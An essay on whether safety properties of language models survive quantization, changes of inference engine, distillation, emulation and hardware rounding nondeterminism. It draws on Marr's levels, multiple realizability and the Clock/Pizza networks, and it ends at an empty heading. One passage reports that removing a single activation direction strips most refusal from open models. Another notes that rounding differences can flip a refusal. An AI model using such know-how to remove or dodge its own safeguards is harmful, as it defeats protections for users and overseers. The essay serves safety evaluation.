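# Whether AI safety properties depend on how a model is implemented

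## What a model is made of and what can change underneath it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A developer chooses a design, then trains the model with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model predicts text well. Further training teaches it to answer questions and refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Developers and outside researchers test the model for safety before release and often afterward.

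People may later run a model in a different form. An engineer can store its weights with fewer digits, move them to another make of chip, run them under different software, or train a smaller model to imitate the original. Any such change intended to preserve the model's behaviour is a *reimplementation*. Some safety claims about a model concern learned behaviour, such as refusal. Others concern protections that engineers add to the model or build around it, such as a statistical watermark in its output, a monitor that reads its internal numbers for signs of misuse, or a chip that hides the weights from the machine's operator. Whether a claim still holds after a reimplementation depends on which part of the running system it relies on.

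### One request, from text to text

gpt-oss-120b makes a convenient specimen, because its developer published the dimensions in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It is also an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone can download the weights, run them and change them.

When a user types a question, software first wraps it in a chat format, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. A tokenizer then cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 201,088. For each token, the model looks up a row of 2,880 numbers. These are the first *activations*, the intermediate numbers that a model produces while processing an input, and they pass through 36 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens. Then a small routing calculation scores 128 sub-networks (the "experts") and picks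 the top four for this token, and the layer adds up their results, counting higher-scoring experts more heavily. So only about 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion weights take part in processing any one token.

After the last layer the model turns its activations into 201,088 *logits*, one score for every token that could come next. The software converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities,

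$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and draws a token. The temperature $T$ sets how adventurous the draw is. As $T$ approaches zero the software simply takes the highest logit every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. The chosen token joins the text, and the calculation runs again for the next one, until the model emits an end marker or the software reaches a length limit.

This loop amplifies small numerical differences. Each step selects a single token, and every later step reads it. If two candidates are nearly level, a slight disturbance in the logits swaps them, and the rest of the answer can change. According to *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026), a shift of 0.1 in a token's log-probability changes its probability by roughly 10 percent, which is enough to flip a close greedy choice. When the two candidates are the first word of a refusal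 and the first word of a helpful answer, the flip may decide whether the model refuses.

Most users reach the loop through a service, which may screen their messages and the model's replies, keep logs and close accounts. The weights include none of these measures. OpenAI therefore warns that some developers who run gpt-oss themselves will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products, and that it cannot revoke access to the weights once they are released.

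### The layers, and who changes them

| Layer | Who changes it, and why |
|---|---|
| Architecture: the layout of the calculation | Model developers, between releases, for more capability or lower cost |
| Number format: how many bits hold each weight | Developers, hosts and volunteers, to fit a model into less memory |
| Runtime software: the "inference engine" that carries out the calculation | Whoever hosts the model, mostly for speed |
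| Chip | Hosts and cloud companies, as price and supply dictate |
| Memory: where the numbers sit, and which ones the software keeps for reuse | Hardware designers and hosts, to avoid waiting and repeated work |
| Surrounding service: filters, logs, limits | The company that sells access, to suit its own rules, costs and customers |

The runtime software, or inference engine, can change a model's results substantially. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines in January 2026. They tested five of them, plus a reference implementation, with the same weights, prompts and chip. On school mathematics problems, one 7-billion-weight model scored 78.47 percent under the reference implementation and 61.87 percent under Ollama, a popular engine for running models at home. In a separate test, the same model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on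 the engine.

Much of the mathematics gap arose because Ollama inserted an extra start-of-text token and, by default, penalised the model for repeating itself, which is unsuitable for long calculations. Removing the token recovered 7.35 points and switching off the penalty recovered 11.67, each measured separately. Anyone who knows about these defaults can correct them. The remaining differences are harder to remove. Engines often store results for the opening of a prompt so that later requests can reuse them, which changes the order in which the chip adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Switching this feature off changed the same model's score on a 198-question science test by 3.54 points under Ollama, but this was a net change of only seven answers. Under another engine, the score moved by one answer in the other direction.

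Even the length limit belongs to this layer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one 8-billion-weight model on the same kind of mathematics problems with a limit of eight tokens and then with 1,024. Accuracy rose from 0.08 percent to 93.18 percent. The weights were the same in both runs, and presumably so was the model's mathematical ability, but the short limit cut off nearly every response before it reached an answer. A safety test based on only the first few tokens of a reply could misjudge a model in the same way.

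Large developers also routinely change chips. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three families of processor, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each needs its own optimizations. The company told customers in 2025, while explaining a series of faults, that it holds these versions to strict standards of equivalence (InfoQ, 2025). One fault was a bug in the compiler for Google's chips, in the step that picks out the highest-scoring tokens. It affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

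The service varies most visibly with open-weight models, because many companies sell access to the same one. Li, He and colleagues tracked 29 providers for *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), and 23 of them were offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Providers can differ in their safety wrappers, their number formats and how much text they accept at once. Li and colleagues therefore describe what a customer buys with eight variables, including the model, the provider and the date. Their company runs a service that measures providers and routes between them, so it has some interest in the differences being large. Their measurements also cover price, speed and reliability much better than the content of the answers. They show that one model name can refer to many services, but not how differently those services respond to harmful requests.

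### Rounding the weights, training new ones, reproducing a machine

*Quantization* stores weights with fewer bits each by rounding every weight to a nearby allowed value. The format OpenAI used for most of gpt-oss groups weights into blocks of 32. Each block shares one scale, and each weight in it gets four bits, enough for the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign. For example, if a block's scale is 1/128, a weight of 0.020 is 2.56 in units of the scale. The nearest allowed value is 3, so the weight becomes 3/128, or about 0.0234. That is a 17 percent error, but errors across weights go in both directions and partly cancel. Including the shared scale, each weight takes 4.25 bits. At 16 bits per weight, the larger gpt-oss model would need about 234 gigabytes. As released, it takes about 65 and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

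OpenAI did its later training with the rounding already in place, so training could compensate for it. Many other quantized copies come from people who round a finished model, and the effect on refusal then has to be measured case by case. A label such as "INT4" (four-bit integers) isn't enough to identify a copy, so Verma says testers should also record the rounding method, the sample data that guided it, the engine version and the hardware.

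*Distillation* produces a different set of weights. An engineer collects a teacher model's outputs, or its logits, and trains a student model to reproduce them. With logits, the engineer usually trains the student to reduce the difference between the two models' next-token probabilities, $\sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}} \log (p_i^{\text{teacher}} / p_i^{\text{student}})$, averaged over the training text. The student can be smaller and can have a different architecture. None of its weights corresponds to any weight in the teacher, and the procedure constrains the student only on the kinds of text that the engineer chose. DeepSeek used distillation to make the model with the 16.6-point gap above, training an existing Qwen model on the outputs of its own much larger R1.

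*Emulation* replaces the machine a model runs on without changing the model. An emulator is a program on one computer that keeps a record of another computer's memory and internal state and updates it instruction by instruction, as the original hardware would. If it does this exactly and gets the same random draws, every activation is identical to the last bit, so the model refuses the same requests as before, only more slowly. Properties of the physical device, such as its timing or a secret key inside the chip, do not carry over. Whoever runs the emulator can also stop the emulated machine at any moment and read its memory.

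### What counts as the substrate

We can sort such changes using three levels described by David Marr (1982), who studied vision in people and machines. He argued that one has to understand an information-processing device at all three levels, and used a supermarket cash register to explain them.

The top level, the computational level, describes what the device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr points out that these conditions define addition, whatever numerals the shop uses. The middle level is a representation and an algorithm, such as decimal digits added from the right with a carry. Thirty-seven could also be written as 100101 or XXXVII,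 and the choice affects how easy calculations are. Multiplying in Roman numerals, for example, is very hard. The bottom level is the physical device. A child using a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the transistors in the register. Marr also gives the example of a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, that never loses at tic-tac-toe.

For a language model, the top level is next-token prediction, the middle level is the transformer architecture with its weights and number format, and the bottom level is the chips. But the analogy fails in one way that matters for safety. A register can be checked against the theory of addition, without comparing it to a second register. Nobody has a theory like that for a chatbot. "Predict the next token" and "refuse harmful requests" are far too loose to determine even one logit, and the exact function exists only in the weights. Anyone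 who rounds those weights can therefore check the result only against the original model, which has flaws of its own.

*Substrate* is a word for everything below the level one cares about. As a working definition, it is the programmable environment in which someone implements a system, and it takes in both of Marr's lower levels. It is always relative to a chosen description. A researcher who studies activations takes the architecture for granted and treats the engine and chip as substrate. For an engineer writing the code that multiplies matrices, the substrate is the chip. For someone auditing a customer-service bot, the entire language model can be substrate, a component the operator might replace over a weekend. (A more formal version of the definition has four parts, one of which is what an observer can see.)

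Which differences matter also depends on what the description covers. A processor can fetch a number from its nearest memory in about a nanosecond, and from more distant memory in ten or twenty. The number's location is irrelevant if the description covers only the model's answers, but it may be all that matters if the description covers what an eavesdropper could learn by timing the machine.

### The copy that people run

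This matters because people often run copies of a model other than the ones its developer tested. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, held more than 2.6 million public model repositories on 28 February 2026. A growing share of downloads goes to altered versions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the site's most popular models and found that quantized ones accounted for 1.1 percent of downloads in 2023, 3.8 percent in 2024 and 12.2 percent in 2025, up to August. Three groups that specialise in repackaging other developers' models together had over 22 percent of recent downloads. Downloads are only a proxy for use, and some repackaging changes only the file layout. Still, many downloads now come through intermediaries rather than directly from the developers who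 ran the safety tests.

The intermediaries do not necessarily repeat those tests. Kadadekar (2026) observes in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* that people often screen quantized copies for quality first and for safety later, if at all. Customers of hosted models cannot assume they get the developer's version either. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and flagged several as different.

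Pape and colleagues call the difference between the tested model and the deployed one a "deployment gap". They also looked at how well researchers document the implementation they test. Among 2,257 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that used locally run open models and released no code, 36 percent named the engine. Readers of the other papers cannot tell which implementation produced the results or whether their own copy matches it.

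## When two implementations count as the same model

"The same model" can mean at least four things: two systems have equal weights, their outputs match bit for bit, their outputs are close enough, or they work the same way internally. Two systems can meet one of these criteria and fail another, and different safety claims depend on different criteria.

### Four tests

Weights are the easiest thing to compare because it only takes a file comparison, but the same weights can produce different text. The 16.6-point gap between two inference engines arose with a single set of weights. Different weights can also produce exactly the same text. Suppose a neuron passes on its input when the input is positive and gives zero otherwise, and an engineer doubles every weight that feeds into it and halves every weight that leads out of it. A file comparison would then report two different models, but their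 outputs would be identical, because doubling and halving are exact in binary arithmetic unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format.

A stricter behavioural standard requires two implementations to produce bit-identical outputs, meaning exactly the same logits on every input. An exact emulator meets this standard. If the original model is small enough, a system that works in a different way can meet it too. For example, a network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 58 has 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so a table with 3,481 rows of logits would reproduce its outputs exactly without doing any addition.

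Most copies can't meet that standard, so people accept outputs within some tolerance. If every logit in the copy is within $\varepsilon$ of the original's, the top token stays the same wherever it leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, and at temperature $T$ the log-probability of any token moves by at most $2\varepsilon/T$. These differences can add up over a long reply. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 1$, the probability of a particular 500-token reply could change by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, though in practice many of the errors would cancel. A tolerance checked only on test inputs also may not hold on other inputs.

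The remaining test is whether two systems share an internal mechanism. Psychologists considered this question long before anyone audited chatbots. Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture (roughly, the same set of basic operations). *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) points out that the Turing test checks only for weak equivalence.

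More testing of the outputs doesn't always help. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built two tiny networks, one with internal loops and one a simple chain, that give the same output probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. They also worked out what it costs to establish a claim about a mechanism. Let $D^*$ be the information that one trial gives, on average, for telling the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. An experimenter who accepts a probability $\alpha$ of wrongly asserting the claim needs at least

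$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average. For the loop and the chain, $D^*$ is zero if the experimenter only sets the input and reads the output at that delay, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. Recording a single unit inside the network is enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

### Substrate, defined formally

The working definition of a substrate has a more formal version with four parts, $(L, [\![\cdot]\!], R, O)$:

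- $L$ is a language, the set of expressions that the substrate accepts. For a language model, an expression is the tokenized input together with the weights.
- $[\![\cdot]\!] : L \to B$ is a map from expressions to behaviour. $B$ is a fixed space of abstract behaviours, such as all possible next-token distributions.
- $R$ is a resource profile: time, memory, energy, numerical precision.
- $O$ is an observable interface, the part of the behaviour that a particular observer can see.

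Running a computation means encoding an input as an expression in $L$, applying the map to get its behaviour in $B$, and exposing some of that behaviour through the interface. A Python program and a C++ program that both sort lists differ in language and resource use, but the map sends both to the same element of $B$.

The interface $O$ is the most useful part for thinking about safety. A tester who counts refusals on a benchmark uses a different interface from a researcher who reads activations. If a model gives harmful answers to prompts outside the benchmark, that failure is already part of its behaviour in $B$, but the tester can't see it through their interface. Trying new prompts changes $O$ but not the model.

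The definition counts precision as a resource, like time, but computing with fewer digits may change the answer, whereas a slower computer only delays it. Changing $R$ can therefore change the map too, so the four parts are less independent than they appear in the notation.

The definition also leaves the choice of $B$ to whoever uses it. This turns out to matter a great deal.

### Clock and Pizza

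In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add whole numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. One network had ordinary attention, which can learn how much to draw from each input, and another had attention fixed at a constant. Both learned to arrange the numbers 0 to 58 on circles, with $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$.

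The network with ordinary attention adds the two angles, much as a person reading a clock face adds three hours to ten o'clock. This means multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which ordinary attention makes possible. The logit for each candidate answer $c$ is

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

Constant attention gives the other network no way to multiply its inputs like this. It takes the midpoint of the two points instead. By a standard trigonometric identity, the midpoint is

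$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\cdot\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The network has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, or in other words which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contains it. Absolute values are enough for this, with no multiplication of inputs, and the logits come out as

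$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor makes the method unreliable when two numbers sit almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where the slices meet. For 0 and 29 on the circle with $k = 1$, the factor is only about 0.03. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of $k$, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

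The two networks give the same answers when intact. Zhong and colleagues then cut each network's number representations down to its three main circles. The Clock network still got every sum right, but the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4 percent, and to 32.8 percent with one circle. So two models that agree on every question can respond differently to the same damage. Quantization is a much gentler kind of damage, but we still may not be able to tell from the original answers alone which of two models will withstand it better.

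Under the four-part definition, an interface that shows logits can distinguish the two networks, but one that shows only the top-scoring answer cannot. The definition comes with a similarity measure that compares the sets of behaviours two substrates can produce, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Clock and Pizza score 1 if $B$ is a space of answer tables and 0 if it is a space of logit functions. Its proposers caution that the measure is not a true metric, because two systems can each resemble a third without resembling each other. A developer who makes successive copies of a model could therefore find each copy similar enough to the one before and still learn little about how the last compares with the first.

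The two networks may not even work differently. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied groups of neurons together instead of one at a time. They found the same disc-shaped arrangement in both architectures, across hundreds of trained networks and in the original Clock and Pizza models. They conclude that both run the same algorithm, and that a true Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally from training. Some of the same researchers had already argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5 is 8. In their account,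 each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together single out one.

Both sets of measurements may well be right, because whether the mechanisms are "the same" depends on how much detail the description keeps. Zhong and colleagues measured how the logits respond to small changes in each input. The Pizza network scored 99 percent and the Clock network 33 percent on their measure of whether the two inputs have matching effects. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the shape of the representations partway through the networks.

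*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of abstraction. Two interpretations are equivalent if any model that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva tested the idea on 600 transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. All were at least 96 percent accurate, but some sorted the list first and others looked for duplicates by counting. The test compares the models' internal representations and doesn't require knowing the algorithm beforehand. Different sorting methods had an average similarity score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting methods.

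They also applied the test to real language models, on a task where the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Models from the Pythia family looked alike inside despite ranging widely in size, and they looked clearly different from GPT-2 models. He and colleagues studied the same task in ten training runs of one small Pythia model. The runs differed only in their random starting point and ended up between 91 and 99 percent accurate. To see which parts carried the answer, the researchers swapped in attention results from a second prompt. They needed results from one attention head in two of the runs, two or three in most, and five in another. These findings are compatible if a single procedure can sit in one head or spread over several. The runs might count as the same model for someone who wants to know what a Pythia model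 is doing, but not for someone whose monitor reads one particular head.

### From the same behaviour to the same safety

There is a simple argument that none of this detail should matter:

1. Safety is a property of behaviour.
2. A faithful reimplementation preserves behaviour.
3. So a faithful reimplementation preserves safety.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the argument works when the emulator is exact and the claim is about what the model writes. Instructions for making a weapon, for example, are equally dangerous whichever chip produced them.

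The idea that different implementations can count as the same model has a precedent in the philosophy of mind. In the 1950s some philosophers held that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, as water is to H₂O. Hilary Putnam replied in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, though their nervous systems are very different. If many kinds of physical state can realize pain, then pain cannot be identical to any one of them. Philosophers call the idea that different physical states can realize the same mental state *multiple realizability*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, it also supported functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. Computer software was a favourite analogy because it runs on many kinds of hardware.

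The objections to multiple realization carry over as well. David Lewis replied to Putnam that identities can be local, so pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number differs from week to week. Other critics doubt that multiple realization is as common as Putnam assumed. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, describes experiments in which researchers rerouted ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could "see", apparently the same function in different tissue, but they saw much worse than ordinary ferrets, and that tissue had developed some features of a normal visual cortex. More generally, Cao argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that a function limits which physical things could perform it, so the more closely one specifies the function, the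 fewer substitutes there are.

Premise 2 has the same problem. If "faithful" means "preserves behaviour", the premise is true by definition, and the argument depends on whether actual copies are faithful. Quantized copies only approximate the original, and distilled copies match it less closely. Even an exact copy of the specification may behave differently.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the hardest case. The experiment used a chip with a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections software could set. Thompson wanted a circuit in a 10-by-10 corner of the grid that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. A program started with 50 random settings of 1,800 bits each, loaded each onto the real chip, scored it, and bred new settings from the better ones with occasional random changes. The circuits had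 no clock to time the waves, and each cell reacted in under five nanoseconds, while a single wave of the higher tone lasts 0.1 milliseconds. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the two tones perfectly.

Only 32 of the 100 cells affected the circuit's performance, and some of those had no wired path to the circuit's output. When Thompson held the output of one such cell constant, the circuit worked very badly. These cells probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also made small errors when the chip was hotter or colder than it had been during evolution.

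Thompson then loaded the same 1,800 bits into a different part of the same chip, and the circuit's score fell by about 7 percent. (Thompson suspected it might fail on another chip of the same type, but did not test one in this experiment.) Another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

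In the formal terms above, the expression stayed the same but the map from expressions to behaviour changed. A simulator that reproduced every logic gate correctly would presumably fail too, because the circuit also depended on physics of the silicon that the gate diagram leaves out. A faithful emulation would have to include that physics.

Language models are much less exposed to this problem because they run on digital chips, which engineers design so that the electrical quirks of neighbouring parts don't affect the result. Some dependence remains, since chips can round differently and training can fit the weights to a particular number format, as it did for gpt-oss. Thompson's proposed remedy, which seems relevant here, was to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures, so that evolution could not rely on the peculiarities of one chip. The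 counterpart for a language model would be to test it under several engines and number formats before making claims about all of them.

Premise 1 is harder to defend. He and colleagues examined five models that refused between 65 and 91 percent of harmful requests. In each model, refusal depended on a single direction in the activations, and removing that direction cut the refusal rate to at most 1.4 percent. No one could have inferred this from the original refusal rates. Observing behaviour is enough to test whether a model refuses, but testing whether its refusals are hard to remove requires looking inside the model or trying to remove them.

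A defender of the premise could reply that what a model would do if someone altered it still counts as its behaviour. I think that reply only moves the difficulty to premise 2, because a faithful copy would then also have to match the original under every alteration. The Clock and Pizza networks show that two systems can behave the same way until someone removes a part.

Other safety claims aren't about the model's behaviour at all. Suppose a thief makes an exact copy of a company's weights. The stolen model behaves just like the original, but the company's security has failed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), where they compare making a model that can't be misused to making a computer that can't be used for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to the blanket statement,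 arguing that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. That seems right, and it is enough to refute the unrestricted version of premise 1.

### Function, mechanism and system

The argument supports only a narrower claim, that a reimplementation preserves a safety property if it preserves whatever that property depends on. It therefore helps to sort safety properties by what they depend on.

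| Property of | Example of a claim | What has to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The function computed | "The model declines 95 percent of these requests" | Its outputs, on the inputs that matter |
| The mechanism inside | "This probe detects harmful intent from the activations" | The internal features that the claim refers to |
| The system that holds and runs the model | "Nobody outside the company can read the weights" | The hardware, keys, software and access rules |

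An exact emulator preserves the model's function and mechanism, but the model now sits in the memory of the emulator operator's computer. Distillation may preserve much of the function while producing a different mechanism, so a finding about the teacher's internals has to be tested again in the student. Moving a model to another company's servers can leave its function and mechanism almost unchanged while replacing the whole system around them.

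"It refuses" can mean three things. It may mean that the model itself declines, which is a fact about its function. It may mean that refusal is built in so that it's hard to remove, which depends on the mechanism. Or it may mean that a filter blocks the request before it reaches the model, in which case someone who downloads the weights gets no refusal.

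## The same weights on different hardware, and emulation

Two servers with identical weights can give different answers to the same question, even if both always choose the highest-scoring token. This is usually a normal effect of rounding, not a fault. Computers round as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends on the order in which the machine adds the terms. That order changes with the chip, the software and the number of other people using the service.

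### Why the order of addition matters

Many language models run in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. The number 257 therefore falls exactly halfway between two allowed values, and the standard rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is zero, which is 256. So if a machine rounds after every addition,

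$$(256 + 1) + 1 \to 256 + 1 \to 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) \to 256 + 2 \to 258.$$

Real chips lose less than this because they normally keep the running total in a 32-bit format and round it to 16 bits at the end. But the 32-bit total is also rounded at each step, so its last digits still depend on the order of addition, and occasionally a tiny difference there changes the final 16-bit result. A single number inside gpt-oss can be the sum of 2,880 products, which can be added in many different orders.

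Part of the order is fixed in the chip. NVIDIA's processors multiply matrices in special units called tensor cores, and the company has not published exactly how these add things up. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give the example of

$$65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001 - 65504 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.001,$$

which should come to 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 chip returns 0.0020 and its L40S returns 0. (The same paper reports that the two chips' tensor cores share a structure, so software may contribute to this particular difference.)

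Software also affects how a chip multiplies matrices. A program that carries out one operation on a graphics chip, or GPU, is called a *kernel*. Libraries contain many kernels for multiplying matrices and pick the one expected to be fastest for the chip and the size of the matrices. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search for the fastest setting on three NVIDIA chips. The search chose the same setting on all three chips for only three of nine matrix sizes. When they repeated it on one chip, the choice changed for one of the nine sizes, because small variations in timing changed which of the nearly equal settings ranked fastest.

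A model's output can also depend on batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum between cores and combine the parts afterwards, which changes the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

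Researchers disagree about why the order of additions varies. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute it to thread scheduling, with results arriving in whatever order the chip's parallel workers finish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quotes their explanation and rejects it. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time, and producing a token normally involves no step whose order depends on which worker finishes first. Consistent with this, only one of 100 kernels in the benchmark for *RESOLVE* (2026), a system for checking GPU kernels, used the kind of addition whose order can vary in this way. If Thinking Machines Lab is right, engineers can remove the variation, even on parallel hardware, by always splitting sums in the same way.

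### From a rounding error to a different answer

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the most probable word changed between two runs of a model. At one point in its answer, the probabilities were 49.75 percent for "know" and 43.91 percent for "have" in one run, and 46.64 percent for "know" and 46.65 percent for "have" in the other. Greedy decoding therefore picked "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and each run continued from a different text.

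Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model's top two tokens are nearly tied, by recording the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions. A change of chip can flip the model's choice only if it shifts this gap by more than the gap's size. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and even at 4 the leading token is about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. But about 1 percent of positions had a gap below 0.1, and in bfloat16 a change of chip typically shifted the gap by 0.063.

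For small $x$, the chance that a gap is below $x$ was roughly $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17. Only half of the shifts go in the direction that causes a flip. Taking $\rho = 0.1$, the chance of a flip at any one token is about

$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 0.063 \approx 0.003,$$

and the chance of at least one flip in $L$ tokens is $1 - (1-p)^L$. That is about 45 percent for a reply of 200 tokens and 95 percent for 1,000. This is a crude version of a calculation that Cooper and colleagues did with the full distributions. Their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the rate they observed, which is quite good for a model that treats every token as independent.

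In the most direct test, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab switched to *batch-invariant* kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

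This consistency makes generation slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 with the better of two batch-invariant versions, though the lab had not tried hard to optimise them. The developers of SGLang, a popular inference engine, adopted the approach within weeks, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Gond, Kamath and colleagues, in *LLM-42* (2026), object that it requires engineers to write new kernels and slows down every request, including those from users who don't care about repeatability. Their alternative generates text with the ordinary fast kernels, periodically checks it against a replay computed in a fixed order, and rolls back if the two differ. The checking slows only the requests that need repeatability.

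### How much accuracy moves

Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 setups: two types of GPU (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The weights, prompts and greedy decoding stayed the same. On AIME'24, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight distilled Qwen model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens. For two models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, the standard deviation of accuracy was under 2 points.

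The 9-point standard deviation amounts to nearly three problems, since the set has 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 easier problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, although more than 90 percent of its answers differed in wording. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and averaged the scores, the standard deviation across batch sizes and GPU counts was below 0.9 points for every model. So rounding changes most long answers and some individual results, but it has little effect on accuracy averaged over many answers.

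More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer. Yuan and colleagues found that with 32-bit numbers throughout, only 2.2 percent of answers to the 500 problems differed between setups. Using 32-bit numbers throughout doubles memory use and running time, so they proposed LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each multiplication. Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast on three models and four question sets, using A100, L40S and H100 chips. Under ordinary bfloat16, between 31 and 100 percent of problems got different replies on at least two of the chips, compared with at most 0.51 percent under LayerCast.

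It did not reach zero everywhere, and extra precision cannot guarantee that it will. The share of vulnerable positions is proportional to the size of the rounding error, so ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many flips. Cooper and colleagues therefore fix the order of addition. Their system, ReproFuse, uses the GPU's general-purpose units instead of tensor cores, because those units follow the IEEE 754 standard for arithmetic to the last bit. It splits each sum based only on the shape of the matrices. The matrix multiplications it covers came out bit-identical on all three chips, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, no reply differed between chips. In the other, one reply differed because a tiny error in the attention step, which ReproFuse leaves to ordinary kernels, changed how a near-exact tie was resolved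 on the H100. The final answer was still the same.

All three chips come from NVIDIA. In principle the method should work on any chip that implements the standard correctly, but Cooper and colleagues describe agreement between different manufacturers' chips as an open problem.

The date in a prompt can also distort such comparisons. The chat format for Llama 3.2, one of the models they tested, inserts the current date into the prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of replies differed between chips for that reason alone. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

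Rounding differences can also affect the weights during training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Usually one program generates the answers and another calculates the adjustments. Because the two programs use different kernels, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model this way on mathematics problems, the model's reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the lab either corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs agree bit for bit. Noise that barely affects a finished model's average score can therefore disrupt training when thousands of steps build on it.

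### Faults that are not rounding

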